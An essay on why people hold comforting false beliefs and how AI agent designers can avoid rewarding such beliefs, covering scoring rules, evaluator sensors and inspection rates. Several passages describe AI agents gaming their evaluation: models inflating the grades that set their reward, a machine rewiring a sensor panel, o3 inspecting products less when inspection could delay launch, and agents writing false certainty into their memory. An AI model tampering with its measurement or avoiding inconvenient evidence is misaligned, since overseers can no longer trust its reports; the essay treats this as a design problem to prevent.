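In 2009 Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution could have favoured any false beliefs because they were false. They concluded that most false beliefs are malfunctions or side effects of a system that works well enough. They found that the best candidates for useful false beliefs were positive illusions, mildly flattering views of oneself and one's prospects.

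The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a specific use for such illusions in 2002. People often give too much weight to immediate costs, and overconfidence can make up for this. Suppose a task costs 4 in effort now and brings 10 later if it succeeds, which it does with probability p. Someone planning ahead wants to do the task if

10p > 4, or p > 0.4

But when the moment comes, this person counts future rewards at only 60 per cent of their value, and will do it only if

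0.6 × 10p > 4, or p > 0.67

If the true chance is 0.5, the task is worth 1 on average, but the person won't do it. They would do it if they believed the chance was 0.7.

The same weakness can make free information harmful. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A person who doesn't know which it is acts on the average, 0.7, and can expect 7 − 4 = 3. A person who finds out will give up if the chance is 0.5, and so can expect only half of 9 − 4, or 2.5. Good's theorem doesn't apply because this person may not choose the best action after learning the truth.

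On a rival view, the preference for comfortable beliefs is a by-product of how brains plan. Animals choose actions by predicting rewards, and a system that responds to predicted rewards may also respond to the prospect of good news. Vellani and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys preferred to learn the size of a reward in advance, particularly when they expected a large one. A wish to protect a flattering self-image seems unlikely to explain that preference.

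The by-product view also explains the stock-market and medical results more easily. Participants preferred good news about shares they couldn't trade, and people most often avoided news about diseases they could do least about. If comfortable beliefs existed mainly to keep people working, the preference should be weak in cases like these, where there is nothing to work on. Defenders of the motivational view can reply that a habit useful in some situations may persist in others, and that hope helps people live with an incurable disease. Both explanations could be partly right, and these experiments weren't designed to decide between them.

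### Why most people would not plug in

People who protect some of their beliefs usually stop well short of complete delusion. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, participants revised their opinion of their own ability more after good news than after bad, but even after good news they revised it less than Bayes' rule required. This caution limits how inaccurate a pleasant belief can become.

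Nozick's experience machine is a thought experiment about whether people would want unlimited delusion if they could have it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine in his 1989 version provides any experiences a person likes for the rest of their life, and the person forgets having plugged in. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's earlier version to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as the risk that the machine would malfunction.

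The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they already had, so he reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then to decide whether to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

| What students were told about their real life | Would leave the simulation |
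|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, notes that each version had only 24 respondents, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The prison result is clearer. Most students wouldn't leave for prison, so they didn't value reality above everything else. But half would leave for Monaco, so those students cared about more than keeping their present life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that risk aversion may also play a part.

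Weijers's own experiments suggest that attachment to the status quo is only part of the explanation. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine and had most of his best experiences there. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points of difference to removing the pull of the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions.

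But the stranger's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Seven of the other eight had misunderstood the terms or ticked the wrong box. People therefore seem to value reality, but many would give it up for enough happiness.

Part of what people value may be contact with particular people. In Weijers's 2018 experiments, 42 per cent of 140 respondents thought they should accept a place in an experience machine. In another group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68 per cent thought so.

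Hibbard's model-based utility gives no preference for true news of his dogs over a forgery when no decision depends on it. Most of Rowland's respondents were not indifferent in a similar case, so an agent that used the formula alone would lack a preference that people seem to have. However, the respondents were judging what would be best for somebody in an imaginary case, not making choices with real consequences.

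The experience machine also makes delusion a single obvious choice, while people usually deceive themselves gradually. In a negotiation study, people read the same legal case either before or after learning which side they would represent. Those who knew their side first made more biased predictions of the judge's ruling, although they were paid for accuracy and had not chosen to deceive themselves. They also failed to reach a settlement more often. An agent could likewise refuse an obvious delusion box but still interpret new evidence a little too favourably each time, so engineers should test for both kinds of self-deception.

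### Score outcomes, not the wait

A designer can remove much of the incentive for comfortable beliefs by scoring the agent only on the final outcome, not on its beliefs along the way. For example, the tank machine with comfort kb would gain nothing by editing its belief if its score depended only on the tank.

The difficulty is that some outcomes take years to arrive, and an agent may learn too slowly if it gets no score until then. But designers can pay for progress without paying for optimism. They can pay the agent for each change in its forecast, then settle the account when the outcome is known, counting a sound tank as 1 and a leaking one as 0:

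| What the machine does | Payment for changing its forecast | Settlement if the tank leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its forecast at 0.6 | 0 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Raises its forecast to 1 | 0.4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.6 |

If the tank is sound, both plans bring a total of 0.4. The early gain always cancels out, so a machine that plans ahead using its present belief has no reason to inflate its forecast. If the machine discounts the future, the payments need a small adjustment. The method works only if the settlement eventually comes, since a machine that expected its owner to replace it before then could keep the 0.4.

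### If beliefs must be scored, avoid concave rewards

When the agent's task is to know something, as when it surveys a seabed, the designer has to score its beliefs. A concave reward would then give the agent a reason to avoid evidence.

Golman and colleagues point out that concave utility over beliefs predicts that people would avoid information far more than they do. In one experiment, participants paid to learn a fact that could not have changed their best choice. People evidently have something, such as curiosity, that counteracts the fear of bad news, but an agent with a concave reward might not.

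A convex reward isn't enough, though. With comfort kb², the machine would gain 0.64k by writing certainty into its memory. It would be better to score the belief against the truth. Suppose the machine loses (b − x)², where b is its probability that the tank is sound, and x is 1 if the tank turns out to be sound and 0 if it leaks:

| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keeps b at 0.6 | −0.24 |
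| Sets b to 1 without looking | −0.40 |
| Reads the accurate gauge | 0 |
| Drills a hole and sets b to 0 | 0 |

An honest machine with belief b expects a score of −b(1 − b). This function is convex, so the machine has reason to seek evidence. It also expects deluding itself to lower its score, as long as it judges that plan by its present belief. But the last row shows that the machine can also forecast well by breaking the tank, which is a problem with rewards for certainty too. Scores for accuracy are therefore safest for facts that the agent can't influence.

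### Keep the evaluator's sensors out of reach

An agent scored on outcomes or accuracy may be able to spoil the measurement. People sometimes do this to avoid learning about themselves. In a classic experiment, psychologists gave some participants test questions with no solution, but praised all participants for their answers. Before a similar second test, everyone could choose between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it. People who had faced the impossible questions, and probably suspected that their success was luck, chose the impairing drug significantly more often. A poor result on the second test would then reveal little about their ability.

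Ring and Orseau's results give the general reason to protect the measurement, and Africa and Ting's models, which inflated the grades that set their reward, provide a small practical example. An independent inspection can help even if the protection isn't perfect. Suppose the owner of the tank checks the panel in a fraction q of jobs and gives a score of 0 for rewiring. The machine then expects 10(1 − q) from rewiring and 9.2 from honest work, so it prefers honest work once

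10(1 − q) < 9.2, or q > 0.08

Checking one job in ten would be enough, as long as the machine can't tell which jobs the owner will check and can't interfere with the inspection.

That condition is hard to guarantee for a capable agent. Engineers may also be wrong about what the agent can reach, as Anthropic's were when a misconfiguration connected their models to the internet. Everitt and colleagues observed that giving the evaluator separate sensors also removes the agent's reason to keep them accurate. So designers should separate the sensors only if they can protect the evaluator's set well enough to make up for that lost incentive.

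### Pay for information that bears on the task

People will pay for facts they can't use, and an agent given a bonus for every bit of information would also seek out such facts. A large enough bonus made it worthwhile for the tank machine to leave the tank unpatched and watch for a leak. The designer could instead base the bonus on the value of information. Reading the gauge before acting would then earn up to 1.2, while watching the panel afterwards or reading random numbers would earn nothing.

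However, designers often don't know in advance what will matter. Vellani and colleagues suggest that people may value apparently useless information because it could become useful later. The office agents missed a client's pregnancy, which was mentioned in an email they hadn't been told to open. Rewarding an agent only for reading the sources its designer listed risks the same kind of mistake. A small general bonus during training could help an agent learn where to look, but after that it is safer to score the final result and let the agent decide what to read.

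Designers should also avoid penalising an agent for what it finds out. In Offer and colleagues' data, fear of stigma was the strongest predictor of avoidance, although this correlation doesn't show that fear of stigma caused the avoidance. OpenAI's o3 also inspected products less often when inspection could delay or cancel a launch. Removing the duty to fix problems would defeat the purpose of inspecting. Designers could instead hold the agent responsible for any problem that a free inspection would have revealed, whether or not it looked, so that it would gain nothing by not knowing.

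### Does an artificial agent need comfort?

Bénabou and Tirole's argument for overconfidence depends on a flaw that designers needn't build in. Their person needs a belief of 0.7 because they undervalue future rewards when it is time to act. An agent that weighs costs and rewards consistently would do the task whenever p is above 0.4, so an accurate belief of 0.5 is enough. Optimism would only harm it. If it added 0.2 to every estimate, it would also take on tasks with a true chance of 0.3 and lose an average of 1 on each.

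The best argument for making an agent optimistic is that optimism encourages exploration. Engineers often give a learning agent high initial estimates for actions it hasn't tried, because an agent with low estimates may never try those actions and learn that it was wrong. The simulated agent that stayed in its corner to avoid traps that didn't exist would have benefited from such optimism. But a designer can get much the same effect by adding a separate bonus for untried actions. The agent then explores without believing anything false, and the designer can later remove the bonus without correcting the agent's beliefs.

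Training might still produce an agent that gives up too easily, as a person might. Correcting how the agent weighs the future would be better than compensating with false beliefs, because those beliefs would affect every other decision that relied on them.

Comfortable beliefs can also benefit people in a way that they may not benefit a machine. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure and distress people get from their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare. A person who declines a test for an incurable disease may have a happier life, and it isn't clear that anyone should talk them out of it. The tank machine's comfort score is a term that someone added to a formula. Unless the machine can feel something, a high score benefits nobody, and the owner may have a leaking tank.

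Human moderation also gives little reason to expect moderation from machines. People can't simply choose what to believe, and most want some contact with reality. But a program with access to its own memory might set a belief to any value, and it would care about reality only if its design or training had made it care. Greater intelligence may not help. Golman and colleagues cite research in which the people who knew most about science were also the most polarised about climate change, perhaps because they were better at defending what they already believed. A more capable machine with comfort k√b would still want b to be high, and would have more ways to keep it high.
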